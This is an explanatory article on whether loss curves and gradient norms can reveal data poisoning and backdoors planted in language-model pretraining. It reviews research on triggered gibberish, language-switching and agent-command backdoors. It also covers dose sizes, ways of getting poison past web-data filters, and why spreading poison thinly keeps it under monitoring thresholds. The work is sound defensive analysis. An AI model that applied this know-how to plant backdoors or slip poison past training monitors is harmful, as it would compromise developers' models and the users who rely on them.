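# Detecting data poisoning in pretraining from loss curves and gradient norms

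## What do loss and gradient norm measure, and why look there for poisoned data?

Data poisoning is deliberate tampering with a machine-learning model's training data to make the trained model misbehave. Large language models are vulnerable to it because much of their pretraining text comes from the public web, where anyone can publish. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge collection of text.

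The loss measures how badly the model predicts its training text, and the gradient norm measures how strongly the current text would change the model. Engineers track both in almost every pretraining run, mainly to catch hardware faults and unstable settings. But both also depend on what the text contains, which makes them an obvious place to look for poisoned data.

### What happens in one training step

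Each training step updates the model once. The software first draws text from the shuffled collection and packs it into sequences of equal length, commonly a few thousand tokens. It joins short documents end to end and splits long ones, so a sequence often holds parts of several documents. The sequences for one step form a batch, which in a large run contains hundreds or thousands of sequences divided among many processors.

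At every position in every sequence, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token. The penalty at that position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really comes next. A near-certain correct prediction costs almost nothing, while a token to which the model gave a probability of 8% costs about 2.5 nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Averaging the penalties gives the batch loss. For a batch of $B$ sequences with $T$ tokens each, it is

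$$L = \frac{1}{B\,T}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\sum_{t=1}^{T} -\ln p_\theta\left(x_{i,t}\mid x_{i,1},\dots,x_{i,t-1}\right)$$

where $x_{i,t}$ is token $t$ of sequence $i$ and $\theta$ stands for all the parameters of the model.

Next comes the gradient. For each parameter, the software computes how much the loss would change if that parameter moved slightly. Because the batch loss is an average over sequences, its gradient $g$ is the average of the sequences' own gradients $g_i$. The global gradient norm is the length of that averaged vector, taken over all $P$ parameters of the model:

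$$g = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} g_i, \qquad \lVert g\rVert = \sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{P} g_{(j)}^2}$$

Here $g_{(j)}$ is the entry of $g$ for parameter $j$. The norm is computed after the gradients are averaged, so gradients that point in opposite directions cancel and don't contribute to it.

Most training code then clips the gradient. If the norm exceeds a cap $c$, often 1.0, the code multiplies the whole vector by $c/\lVert g\rVert$, which shortens it without changing its direction. Training code usually logs the norm from before clipping, which matters for monitoring because the clipped norm can never exceed the cap. Finally, the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes, updates the model, and the next step begins.

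To illustrate the averaging, suppose a model has two parameters and its batch holds four sequences of equal length, the last of which is unusual.

| Sequence | Loss (nats per token) | Gradient | Gradient norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 | (1.0, 0.2) | 1.02 |
| 2 | 2.6 | (0.8, −0.2) | 0.82 |
| 3 | 2.5 | (1.2, 0.0) | 1.20 |
| 4 (odd) | 6.5 | (0.0, 4.0) | 4.00 |
| Whole batch | 3.5 | (0.75, 1.0) | 1.25 |

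If the fourth sequence had been ordinary, with a loss of 2.5 and a gradient of (1.0, 0.0), the batch loss would have been 2.5 and the norm 1.0. The odd sequence's loss is 4 nats per token higher than an ordinary one's, but it raises the batch loss by only 1. Its gradient is four times the usual length and raises the logged norm by a quarter.

Clipping at 1.0 scales the batch gradient to (0.6, 0.8). The larger component is still along the second axis, where the gradients of the three ordinary sequences sum to zero. So clipping limits the size of the step but doesn't remove the odd sequence's influence on it. An odd sequence can also lower the norm. If its gradient were (−3.0, 0.0), it would cancel the other three exactly and the logged norm would drop to zero.

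### Poison, backdoors and triggers

Researchers use "poisoning" loosely, and Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) separate two meanings in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*. In data poisoning, the attacker changes only the training data, and the victim trains on it with an unmodified procedure. In model poisoning, the attacker changes the training procedure, for instance by substituting a different loss function. Loss curves are of interest mainly against data poisoning, since an attacker who can change the loss function can probably change the training log too.

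A poisoned document is one that an attacker has placed in the training data to make the model misbehave, and the poison rate is the share of training tokens that come from such documents. The older literature on image classifiers describes an attack as a change to both an example's input and its label. Pretraining text has no separate labels. The next token serves as the label, so whoever writes a document controls both the input and the label.

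Some poison makes the model worse in general. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, calls this sabotage in *3. Development-time threats*, a chapter of its guide to AI security. OWASP considers sabotage relatively easy to detect because the damage shows on regular inputs. A backdoor makes the model misbehave only when the input contains a particular phrase or pattern, called the trigger. A well-made backdoor has little effect on other inputs, so it barely changes the clean loss, which is the loss on held-out text that contains no poison. The attack success rate is the share of test prompts containing the trigger on which the model misbehaves as the attacker intended.

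That makes backdoors hard to find after training. OWASP points out that a model has no code for a reviewer to search, that people can't interpret its parameters by looking at them, and that testers mostly try normal cases. Someone who doesn't know the trigger is unlikely to type it by chance. The best argument for monitoring training is that it is the only stage at which the model is certain to process the trigger, because it has to learn the trigger from the data.

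### Two attackers

An attacker without access to the developer's systems can publish text on the web, or alter existing pages, and wait for a crawler to collect it. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, study an attacker who can alter a fixed number of training examples and wants the model to behave normally whenever the trigger is absent. For pretraining, they assume the attacker poisons the data through the public web, which Nicholas Carlini and colleagues had earlier judged practical. In one variant, the dataset consists of links, and whoever controls a linked page can change its content after the dataset's makers have looked at it.

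An outside attacker's text has to get through the developer's filters. The developer also shuffles the data, so the attacker can't choose which batch each document lands in, and the attacker can't see the loss and gradient norm curves to check whether the poisoned documents affected them visibly. The result is typically a small number of poisoned documents spread across a very long training run.

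An insider works for the developer or a data supplier, or has broken into the systems of either, and swaps data after the filters have run. According to OWASP, this can happen at the supplier, in transit, or in storage. The insider may be able to choose how much poison to add, at which step, and whether to pack it into a few batches or spread it evenly. They may also be able to read the defenders' dashboards, and if they know the alarm threshold, they can stay under it. But a swap leaves evidence unrelated to loss, because the files the model trained on no longer match those the team approved.

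### Why poison might show, and what the guidance recommends

People monitor loss and gradient norm in the hope that poisoned documents will stand out as unusual text. A model partway through training already predicts ordinary text fairly well, so a document that breaks the usual patterns should have a higher loss per token, and the larger errors should produce a larger gradient.

Poisoned documents vary in how hard they are for a model to predict. In the main experiments of Souly and colleagues, the model learns to produce gibberish after a trigger, and the poisoned documents contain long stretches of randomly drawn tokens, which no model can predict well. They also trained a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. A document that teaches this can be fluent in both languages, in which case it is hard to predict mostly at the point where the language changes.

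Fendley and colleagues define input stealthiness as how well poisoned data avoid detection by an algorithm or a human reviewer, and they object to other authors using "stealthiness" to mean a low poison rate. Both properties matter for loss monitoring, because a low poison rate hides an attack from averages, however bizarre each document is, and ordinary-looking text hides it even when documents are examined one by one. Fendley and colleagues also note that research covers insertion and substitution but hardly touches attacks that delete data, which a search for odd documents would miss because the attacker adds none.

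Security guidance nonetheless recommends monitoring the loss. In *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning*, part of OWASP's list of the top ten risks for language-model applications, the ninth of ten preventive measures reads: "Monitor training loss and analyze model behavior for signs of poisoning." The next sentence recommends thresholds only for anomalous model outputs. OWASP doesn't say how large a change in loss should count as a sign of poisoning, and none of the ten measures involves gradient norms. Most of the others concern the data and who can access them, such as tracking where data come from, vetting vendors and keeping datasets under version control.

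In a passage on autonomous agents, OWASP's chapter on development-time threats similarly advises developers to watch for "unexpected loss landscapes" during training. Strictly, a loss landscape is the loss as a function of the model's parameters, which nobody plots during a large run, so the phrase presumably means the loss curve. The sentence about training loss quoted above is from the 2025 edition of the top-ten list. A new edition, OWASP (2026), came out in August 2026 and renumbered poisoning as LLM05.

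### Detection as a statistical test

"Monitor the loss" becomes a usable instruction only once somebody decides what counts as an alarm. In statistical terms the monitor tests the hypothesis that the data are clean. It computes some number $S$, such as the batch loss, and raises an alarm when $S$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$. Two probabilities describe how good it is:

$$\text{false alarm rate} = P(S>\tau \mid \text{clean}), \qquad \text{detection power} = P(S>\tau \mid \text{poisoned})$$

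Raising the threshold lowers both the false alarm rate and the detection power. The gap between them depends on how large a shift the poison causes relative to the variation in clean data. Suppose that $S$ follows a bell curve on clean data, with standard deviation $\sigma$, and that poison moves the whole curve up by $\delta$. A threshold 3.09 standard deviations above the clean average gives a false alarm rate of 0.1%. If $\delta$ is $5\sigma$, the detection power is about 97%. If $\delta$ is $0.1\sigma$, it is 0.14%, and the monitor is hardly better than an alarm that goes off at random. In real training, the loss falls as the model learns, so a sensible monitor compares each value with recent ones. Clean runs also produce more extreme values than a bell curve would.

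The number of false alarms depends on how many tests a monitor runs as well as on its false alarm rate. A rate of 0.1% produces about 100 false alarms over 100,000 training steps, and about 100,000 if the monitor tests each of 100 million documents. Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in every model size they tried. If the 100 million documents included 250 poisoned ones and the monitor caught them all, it would still flag about 400 times as many clean documents.

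Developers can apply such a test at several levels, from the whole run down to the single document.

| Level | What the developer reads | What the number averages over |
|---|---|---|
| Run | The whole loss curve, or the final clean loss, against a reference run or a forecast | The entire run or test set |
| Step | Batch loss and global gradient norm | Every sequence in the batch |
| Device | Loss and gradient norm for one processor's share of the batch | Often only a few sequences |
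| Document | Loss or gradient of one document | The tokens of that document |

Standard logs hold the run and step figures, which are aggregate signals. The device figures are available briefly at each step, but most training code discards them once the processors combine their results. Per-document signals take more work. Training already computes a penalty for each token, so getting a document's loss only requires tracking where the document begins and ends within its sequence. This tracking matters because a poisoned document can share its sequence with other text. The poisoned documents of Souly and colleagues averaged 1,680 tokens, and one of that length would fill about two fifths of a 4,096-token sequence. The gradient of a single document is harder to get, because ordinary training code adds gradients together as it computes them, without storing them separately.

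Each move down the table reduces the dilution shown in the toy batch but increases the number of tests. Single web documents also vary far more than averages over thousands of sequences do from step to step, so a monitor that tests single documents must distinguish poison from the many harmless documents that are just as hard to predict, such as broken tables, server logs and pages of spam.

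## How few poisoned documents does it take to corrupt a model?

Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor, however much clean text was in the training data. Backdoors with more complicated effects have needed more documents. This matters for monitoring because a fixed number of documents makes up a smaller share of a larger dataset, and that share limits how far the poison can move an average.

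### The older assumption of a fixed percentage

Earlier researchers usually assumed that the attacker controlled a percentage of the training data. In *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) set it at 0.1% of tokens. They trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each. They then turned the models from text predictors into chatbots through two stages of post-training, adding no poison to either. The first was supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates good answers, and the second was direct preference optimization, in which it learns to favour the better of two answers.

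They tried four attacks. Three used a trigger meant to make the model write gibberish, repeat its confidential instructions, or comply with harmful requests. The fourth had no trigger and biased the model towards one product, or one false claim, whenever a user asked for a comparison. Three of the four still had a measurable effect after post-training. The exception was the attack meant to make the model comply with harmful requests, although its trigger often made the model's answers incoherent. The gibberish attack was the strongest and succeeded on up to 100% of triggered prompts. Without the trigger, the poisoned models wrote gibberish no more often than clean ones.

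Zhang and colleagues then repeated the gibberish attack at lower poison rates. A rate of 0.01% worked about as well as 0.1%, and the lowest rate with a clear effect was 0.001%, or 1 million tokens out of 100 billion. But every model had the same amount of training data, so a given percentage always meant the same number of tokens. The experiment therefore couldn't show whether an attacker needs to poison a certain percentage of the data or a certain number of tokens.

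The difference is large. Developers train bigger models on more text, and a common rule, Chinchilla scaling, calls for about 20 tokens per parameter. A model with 13 billion parameters would then need 260 billion tokens. An attacker who had to poison 0.1% of them would need 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used. If attackers do need a fixed percentage of the data, size alone gives large training runs some protection.

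### 250 documents at every model size

Souly and colleagues tested the assumption by fixing the number of poisoned documents while the dataset grew, so that the poison rate fell. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. The datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. For each of the eight combinations of model and dataset size, they inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions and trained three models at each count, for a total of 72.

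Souly and colleagues used the gibberish attack of Zhang and colleagues as the backdoor because researchers can measure it without post-training. To test a model, they had it continue 300 passages of held-out text, once with the trigger appended and once without. They computed the perplexity of the continuations, which is the exponential of the average loss per token and is low for coherent text and very high for random tokens. They counted the attack as a success if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because the text had by then visibly deteriorated.

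With 250 documents, the rise in perplexity exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size and amount of data. (A perplexity of 200 corresponds to a loss of about 5.3 nats per token.) The attack failed with 100 documents. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the standard dataset for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Continuations stayed coherent when the trigger was absent.

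The backdoor also appeared at similar stages of training in models of different sizes, most clearly with 500 documents. Random placement spreads the poison evenly, so every model had trained on about half of it by the halfway point. The backdoor therefore appeared after a similar number of poisoned documents in each model, even though the amount of clean text differed greatly. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution of the poison by clean text.

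The paper's title uses "near-constant" fairly loosely. The experiment places the threshold somewhere between 100 and 250 documents at each model size, so the true requirement could double from the smallest model to the largest without the experiment detecting it. But a requirement proportional to the data would have grown more than twentyfold, which the results rule out.

The same pattern held in fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen dataset. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5-turbo to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed the number of poisoned examples needed. When the trigger instead made GPT-3.5-turbo switch the language of its answer, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples brought the attack success rate above 80% at all three dataset sizes. The learning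 rate, which sets how far each step moves the parameters, mattered more. In one series of runs, lowering it by a factor of 16 raised the number needed from 20 to 90.

Clean data can even strengthen a backdoor, as Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues found in *Homeopathic Learning* (2026). They told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A copy of the original model fine-tuned on those lists alone never answered in German. When they mixed in 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users, the copy answered 72% of prompts mentioning Michael in German. Their explanation is that the poisoned examples alone could tie the German to either the task or the name, and the clean examples rule out the task. The effect was strongest when the clean examples closely resembled the poisoned ones, and it still required a minimum number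 of poisoned examples. It is untested whether ordinary web text can have the same effect in pretraining.

### Spreading the poison thinly

Training from scratch is expensive, so Souly and colleagues studied how the poison was arranged using Pythia, a family of open models with published checkpoints from throughout training. They took the 6.9-billion-parameter model about halfway through its 143,000 batches and resumed training with poisoned text added. This time the backdoor was the switch from English to German. Each batch held 1,024 sequences, and in a poisoned sequence a German translation replaced 300 tokens after the trigger.

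Runs of 300 steps used poison rates from 0.1% to 5%, far higher than those in the main experiments. Here too, models that had trained on the same number of poisoned sequences had similar attack success rates, whatever share of the data those sequences made up.

They also varied the share of poisoned sequences in each poisoned batch (10%, 25% or 50%) and how often those batches appeared (every step, every second step or every fifth step). For a given share, the frequency of poisoned batches made no difference to the number of poisoned sequences needed. When the share was higher, the attack needed more poisoned sequences in total. Souly and colleagues suggest that the model has to take a certain number of separate training steps on poisoned data, and that putting the same number of poisoned sequences into fewer batches provides fewer of those steps. They haven't tested this explanation, and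 they expect poison in realistic attacks to be too sparse for the effect to matter.

An attacker therefore loses nothing by spreading poisoned documents thinly across the training data. This makes monitoring harder, because a batch that is half poison is much easier to notice than one with a single bad document. Suppose the 13-billion-parameter run had used batches of a million tokens. It would have taken 260,000 steps, with a poisoned document appearing about once every 1,000 steps. Most likely no batch would have held two, so detection would depend on how much one document can change the loss or gradient norm of its batch.

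Training on more clean text first didn't protect the model either. Souly and colleagues took Pythia checkpoints from 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches into training and trained each one on fully poisoned batches, with the same learning rate throughout. Four of these batches produced a high attack success rate in all three checkpoints.

### How long the backdoor lasts

Training on clean text after the poison weakens the backdoor. Once the attack success rate on Pythia had reached nearly 100%, Souly and colleagues continued training on clean data for at least 1,700 steps, and the rate slowly fell. How fast it fell depended on how they had arranged the poison, but they could not explain how. In one pair of runs, the backdoor that faded faster at first was stronger after 3,000 steps.

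Later clean training also made the backdoor more precise. Immediately after poisoning, the model sometimes switched to German in response to phrases that only resembled the trigger. Clean training soon corrected these mistakes, which a tester might have noticed, but the response to the real trigger faded only slowly. Poison that arrives early in a run may therefore leave fewer accidental clues by the end. Standard benchmarks didn't reveal the backdoor either, since one of the poisoned models scored within about one percentage point of the clean original on eight of them.

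Post-training could in principle remove the backdoor. To simulate this, Souly and colleagues trained the poisoned Pythia model on 2,000 German questions with English answers, which reduced the attack success rate almost to zero. With GPT-3.5-turbo, about 100 such examples reduced it to below 30%. But these examples targeted the behaviour the attack had planted, and a developer who doesn't know what the backdoor does can't choose examples as well.

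Souly and colleagues leave open whether such backdoors persist through realistic post-training, and whether more complex behaviour needs more poison. Anthropic, the AI company that carried out the research with two British institutes, limits the finding to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that the largest model tested was much smaller than frontier models. It concludes that the result makes poisoning more plausible but doesn't prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data.

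### Backdoors in agents

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) investigated both open questions. They backdoored an agent, a model that carries out tasks by issuing commands to a computer, so that it ran a command chosen by the attacker. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poison. All later training was clean and consisted of supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimization and finally reinforcement learning, in which the agent was rewarded for solving command-line tasks correctly.

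They compared two triggers. One was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to place where the agent will read it. The other was ordinary text, file paths containing a certain company's name, which can occur on a user's machine without the attacker doing anything. They ran the agent 32 times on each test prompt and counted the attack as successful if the command appeared at least once. The table gives average success over three training runs, after all post-training.

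| Model size | Ordinary-text trigger | Rare-string trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

If we count single attempts instead, the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the command 50.9% of the time with the ordinary-text trigger and 1.8% with the rare string. Results varied widely between runs that differed only in random seed, ranging from 24% to 84% for the middle size with the ordinary-text trigger. The amount of poison was the same for all three sizes, so the higher rates further down the table suggest that larger models are more vulnerable.

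Without the trigger, the poisoned agents behaved normally. They never issued the malicious command on a standard set of command-line requests, and they issued it in at most 0.06% of attempts on copies of the rare-string prompts with the trigger removed. Their benchmark scores were also close to those of clean models. After pretraining, the 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% with poison and 58.3% without.

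Even someone who knew the trigger could have been misled by testing for the backdoor at the end of pretraining. One of the 4-billion-parameter models then responded to just 1.3% of prompts containing the ordinary-text trigger, but after post-training, all three responded to more than 87%. Hu and colleagues explain that a freshly pretrained model hasn't yet learned the conversation format used in their tests, which it learns during fine-tuning.

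The form of the poison also mattered. Some documents imitated conversations in which an agent obeyed the trigger. Others stated the association as a fact in ordinary technical prose, such as commit messages. The figures in the table are for the prose documents. With the imitated conversations, the success rate at the largest size was 3.2% for the ordinary-text trigger and zero for the rare string. The prose documents were therefore more effective, and they also look more like normal training text.

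Much smaller doses worked poorly. With the rare-string trigger, the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the command on 0.8% of prompts after 50,000 poisoned documents and on 1.4% after 2,500. Hu and colleagues trained only one model at each dose, and they attribute the higher rate at the smaller dose to chance. The attack never succeeded in five runs with 250 documents across all three model sizes. That number was enough for gibberish, but this experiment changed several things at once: the behaviour was more complicated, the backdoor had to survive post-training, and the documents were much shorter.

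### Getting past the filters

In all of these experiments the researchers put the poison directly into the training data. An outside attacker first has to get it there. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chance that text posted in a web page's comment section ends up in a pretraining dataset. They multiplied three probabilities:

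$$P(\text{included}) = P(\text{page has comments}) \times P(\text{text extracted}) \times P(\text{page passes filters})$$

They took pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that supplies most open pretraining datasets, and replaced existing comments with short questions and answers, without posting anything on live sites. Comments appeared on 3.4% of pages. The software that extracts plain text kept 71.9% of the inserted comments, and 5.5% of those pages then passed the rules and quality filters of Dolma 3, an open dataset. Multiplying these rates gives about 0.13%, which would affect more documents than the whole of Wikipedia, which makes up 0.067% of Dolma 3. The same method showed that attackers can't use online advertisements this way, because the ad text doesn't reach the extracted page.

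From this, Graf and colleagues calculate that an attacker who wants 250 poisoned documents in the final dataset would have to try 100,000 to 1 million pages. This probably understates the difficulty, because only 84,429 of the 372,883 pages with comment systems had forms that accept comments without an account, and some sites will block automated posting in ways that an archived page doesn't reveal. The comparison with 250 documents is also uneven, because the inserted comments averaged fewer than 40 words, while the poisoned documents of Souly and colleagues averaged 1,680 tokens.

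Some kinds of poison would also survive data cleaning more often than others. Some developers have a language model rewrite web text into cleaner prose before training. When Graf and colleagues tried this, gibberish poison survived in 1.2% of documents, while biased claims written in fluent English survived in 65.3%. Gibberish, which should be the easiest poison to spot by its loss, is therefore also the kind that data cleaning is most likely to remove.

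They also trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on such biased claims, which favoured one company or product over a rival. At a poison rate of 0.001%, the share of test questions on which the model preferred the favoured name rose by 3 percentage points in the smallest model and by 11 in the largest. The larger models were also trained on more data, so the same rate meant about 26,000 poisoned tokens for the smallest and 520,000 for the largest. This fits the view that the amount of poison matters more than the percentage, though model size increased too.

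Supervised fine-tuning removed most of this bias, reducing it from 11 points to about 2 in the largest model. Larger models kept less of the bias than smaller ones, whereas Hu and colleagues found stronger backdoors in larger models after post-training. The two groups used different behaviours, poison and training recipes, and neither result explains the other.

### Comparing doses in tokens

Document counts are hard to compare across these experiments because the documents differ so much in length. Hu and colleagues' poisoned documents averaged about 200 tokens, judging by their stated rates, so 2,500 of them contain roughly as much text as Souly and colleagues' 250. The smallest effective doses for the trigger-based attacks are fairly similar when measured in tokens.

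| Experiment | Effect of the trigger | Smallest dose with an effect | Smaller dose without a clear effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Gibberish, after post-training | 1 million tokens | 100,000 tokens |
| Souly and colleagues | Gibberish, after pretraining | 420,000 tokens | 168,000 tokens |
| Hu and colleagues | Malicious command, after post-training | 500,000 tokens (1.4% of prompts) | 50,000 tokens |

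The agreement is only rough. The tested doses were widely spaced, and the result in the last row comes from a single model. In smaller models, 2,500 of the same documents had almost no effect. None of these experiments went beyond 13 billion parameters or 260 billion tokens. If half a million poisoned tokens were also enough in a training run of 10 trillion tokens, the poison would be one token in 20 million.

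## How far can one poisoned document move the loss and gradient norm of its batch?

In a large training run, one poisoned document barely changes the loss or gradient norm of its batch. Even a page of gibberish raises the loss by only about a third of the typical variation between clean batches, and the gradient norm by roughly 2% at most. Both measures combine thousands of sequences, and the effect of any one sequence shrinks as the batch grows.

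### The dilution law

Suppose a batch holds $B$ sequences. The losses of ordinary sequences have standard deviation $s$, and one odd sequence has a loss $D$ nats per token above their mean. Because the batch loss is an average, the odd sequence raises it by $D/B$.

Clean batches also differ from one another, because each contains a different sample of text. If the sequences enter the batch independently, the average of $B$ losses has a standard deviation of $s/\sqrt{B}$. What matters for detection is the ratio of the shift to this noise:

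$$\text{signal} = \frac{D/B}{s/\sqrt{B}} = \frac{D}{s\sqrt{B}}$$

A poisoned document is harder to see in a larger batch, even though the loss curve is smoother, because the shift it causes shrinks as $1/B$ while the noise shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{B}$, where $B$ is the batch size. Making the batch four times as large therefore halves the signal-to-noise ratio. If $k$ such sequences land in the same batch, the ratio is about $k$ times as large.

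The formula makes a poisoned document look easier to detect than it is, because real loss curves have other sources of variation. The model changes at every step, the loss drifts downwards, and imperfect shuffling makes batches differ more than they would by chance.

### A worked example

The following numbers are calculated for illustration, not measured in a real run. They are modelled on the largest experiment by Souly and colleagues, who scattered 250 poisoned documents at random through 260 billion tokens.

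| Quantity | Assumed value |
|---|---|
| Batch | 2,048 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or 4.2 million tokens |
| Length of the run | 62,000 steps |
| Poisoned document | 1,680 tokens of gibberish, all in one sequence |
| Loss on gibberish | 12.2 nats per token |
| Loss on ordinary text | 2 nats per token |
| Scatter between sequences, $s$ | 0.5 nats per token |

The poisoned document fills 82% of its sequence, and its loss is 10.2 nats per token above normal. This raises the sequence's mean loss by $D = 0.82 \times 10.2 \approx 8.4$ nats per token. The batch loss is an average over 2,048 sequences, so it rises by about 0.004 nats. Noise in the batch loss has a standard deviation of $0.5/\sqrt{2048} \approx 0.011$ nats, so the shift is 0.37 standard deviations.

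Suppose the developer sets an alarm three standard deviations above the recent average. If the noise follows a bell curve, the alarm goes off on 0.135% of clean steps, or about 84 times during the run. On a poisoned step the chance rises to 0.43%, so the alarm would catch about one of the 250 poisoned steps. The developer would have no way to tell that alarm from the 84 false ones.

Real monitors are often stricter. The technical reports *K2-V2* (2025) and *K2-Horizon* (2026), which document the training of two openly released model families, score each step by how many typical fluctuations its loss lies above the median of roughly the preceding 1% of the run. *K2-Horizon* treats the first step with a score above 5 as the start of a spike. In the example, about 14 gibberish documents would have to land in one batch to raise its loss by five standard deviations. With 250 documents scattered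 over 62,000 steps, there is about a 40% chance that some batch holds two of them, and practically no chance that any holds 14.

### Changing the assumptions

Souly and colleagues don't give the batch size for the models they trained from scratch. Their Pythia experiments used batches of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, half the size assumed here. In *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*, Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 1.7 billion parameters to find the batch size that gives the lowest loss. The best batch size was about 1.6 million tokens for their largest model trained on 100 billion tokens, and it grew with roughly the square root of the amount of data and more slowly with model size. Extending their formula to 13 billion parameters and 260 billion tokens gives about 3.3 million tokens, although that is well beyond the range they tested.

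The next table keeps the other assumptions and changes the number of sequences in a batch.

| Sequences per batch | Shift in batch loss (nats) | Noise (nats) | Signal (standard deviations) | Documents needed in one batch for five standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.033 | 0.031 | 1.05 | 5 |
| 1,024 | 0.008 | 0.016 | 0.52 | 10 |
| 2,048 | 0.004 | 0.011 | 0.37 | 14 |
| 8,192 | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.18 | 28 |

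If the best batch size grows roughly with the square root of dataset size, a dataset 100 times larger calls for batches about eight times larger, which reduces each document's signal to about a third.

The scatter $s$ depends on the text and the model. Ajroldi and colleagues measured the loss of a 50-million-parameter model on 204,800 held-out sequences and estimated that the average had a standard error of 0.00063 nats. Multiplying by the square root of 204,800 gives $s \approx 0.29$ for single sequences. Larger models had smaller standard errors. The sequences were 4,096 tokens long, which averages out more of the variation than shorter ones would, and the text had already been filtered for quality. A mixture of code, web pages and several languages would probably vary more.

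If we use their figure with batches of 1,024 sequences of 4,096 tokens, which leaves the tokens per batch unchanged, the signal is 0.46 standard deviations instead of 0.37. The three-sigma alarm would then catch one or two of the 250 documents.

The assumed loss of 12.2 nats per token on the poisoned document is a high estimate. It is the natural logarithm of 200,000, roughly the size of the vocabulary from which Souly and colleagues drew their gibberish, and is the lowest average loss a model can achieve on tokens drawn uniformly from that vocabulary. But each of their documents began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text and contained only 400 to 900 random tokens. For the documents to average 1,680 tokens, the model's own tokenizer must have split the gibberish into smaller pieces, each easier to predict than a whole token. Spreading the minimum loss on 650 random tokens over the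 whole document gives about 5 nats per token. A model that hasn't yet learned to expect gibberish would have a higher loss than that.

The table below shows the signal for three levels of loss and three levels of scatter in a batch of 2,048 sequences. The bottom row could describe fluent poison that is only slightly harder to predict than ordinary text.

| Loss on the poisoned document (nats per token) | $s = 0.3$ | $s = 0.5$ | $s = 1.0$ |
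|---|---|---|---|
| 12.2 | 0.62 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

None of these combinations brings a single document near one standard deviation.

### Adding up the whole run

A monitor could also add up the evidence from every step. The 250 shifts accumulate, but so does the noise from all the clean steps. For $k$ poisoned documents in a run of $N$ sequences, the signal in the total is

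$$\frac{kD}{s\sqrt{N}}$$

The signal no longer depends on the batch size, because a sum over the run is the same however the developer divides it into batches. In the example, $N$ is about 127 million and the signal is again about 0.37 standard deviations. It matches the single-step figure only because 250 happens to be close to the square root of 62,000. With 10 trillion tokens and the same 250 documents, the signal would fall to 0.06.

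Even these figures assume that the developer knows exactly what the average loss would have been without poison. In practice, the developer would have to compare the loss with another run or a forecast. The 250 documents raise the average loss over the whole run by only 0.000016 nats. Ajroldi and colleagues trained a 50-million-parameter model with five random seeds, varying its starting parameters and the order of its data. The final loss had a standard deviation of 0.0027 nats across seeds, about 160 times the shift from the poison.

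*Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports similar evidence from the training loss of a 124-million-parameter model. The smoothed loss curves of runs that differed only in random seed were, on average, substantially more than 0.0026 nats apart. Both measurements come from small models, and larger ones may vary less, but the variation would have to be hundreds of times smaller before a comparison between runs could reveal this amount of poison.

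### The same calculation for gradients

The gradient norm needs a slightly different calculation, because the software averages vectors first and measures the length afterwards. Let $G$ be the true gradient, meaning the average over all the text the model could draw. Each sequence's gradient is $G$ plus a deviation of its own. When the software averages $B$ of them, the deviations partly cancel. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, give the expected squared norm of the result:

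$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert g\rVert^2 = \lVert G\rVert^2 + \frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)}{B}$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of single-sequence gradients, and its trace $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)$ is their average squared distance from the mean gradient. The first term comes from the direction the sequences share, and the second comes from sampling noise. Because of the second term, larger batches have smaller gradient norms. *Revisiting the Adam-SGD Gap in LLM Pre-Training* (2026) derives an upper bound on the norm that also falls as batch size grows, consistent with its measurements.

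Suppose one sequence in the batch has a gradient 10 times the usual length. Its squared length is 100 times the usual, so it contributes as much to the noise term as 100 ordinary sequences. In a batch of 2,048, that raises the noise term by $99/2048$, or about 5%. The norm itself rises by about 2.4% if the noise term makes up the whole squared norm, and by less if the shared direction makes up part of it.

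This assumes that the odd gradient is nearly perpendicular to the sum of the others, as unrelated vectors with billions of entries usually are. The norm could rise by about 22% if the odd gradient pointed in the same direction as that sum, or fall by about as much if it pointed the opposite way.

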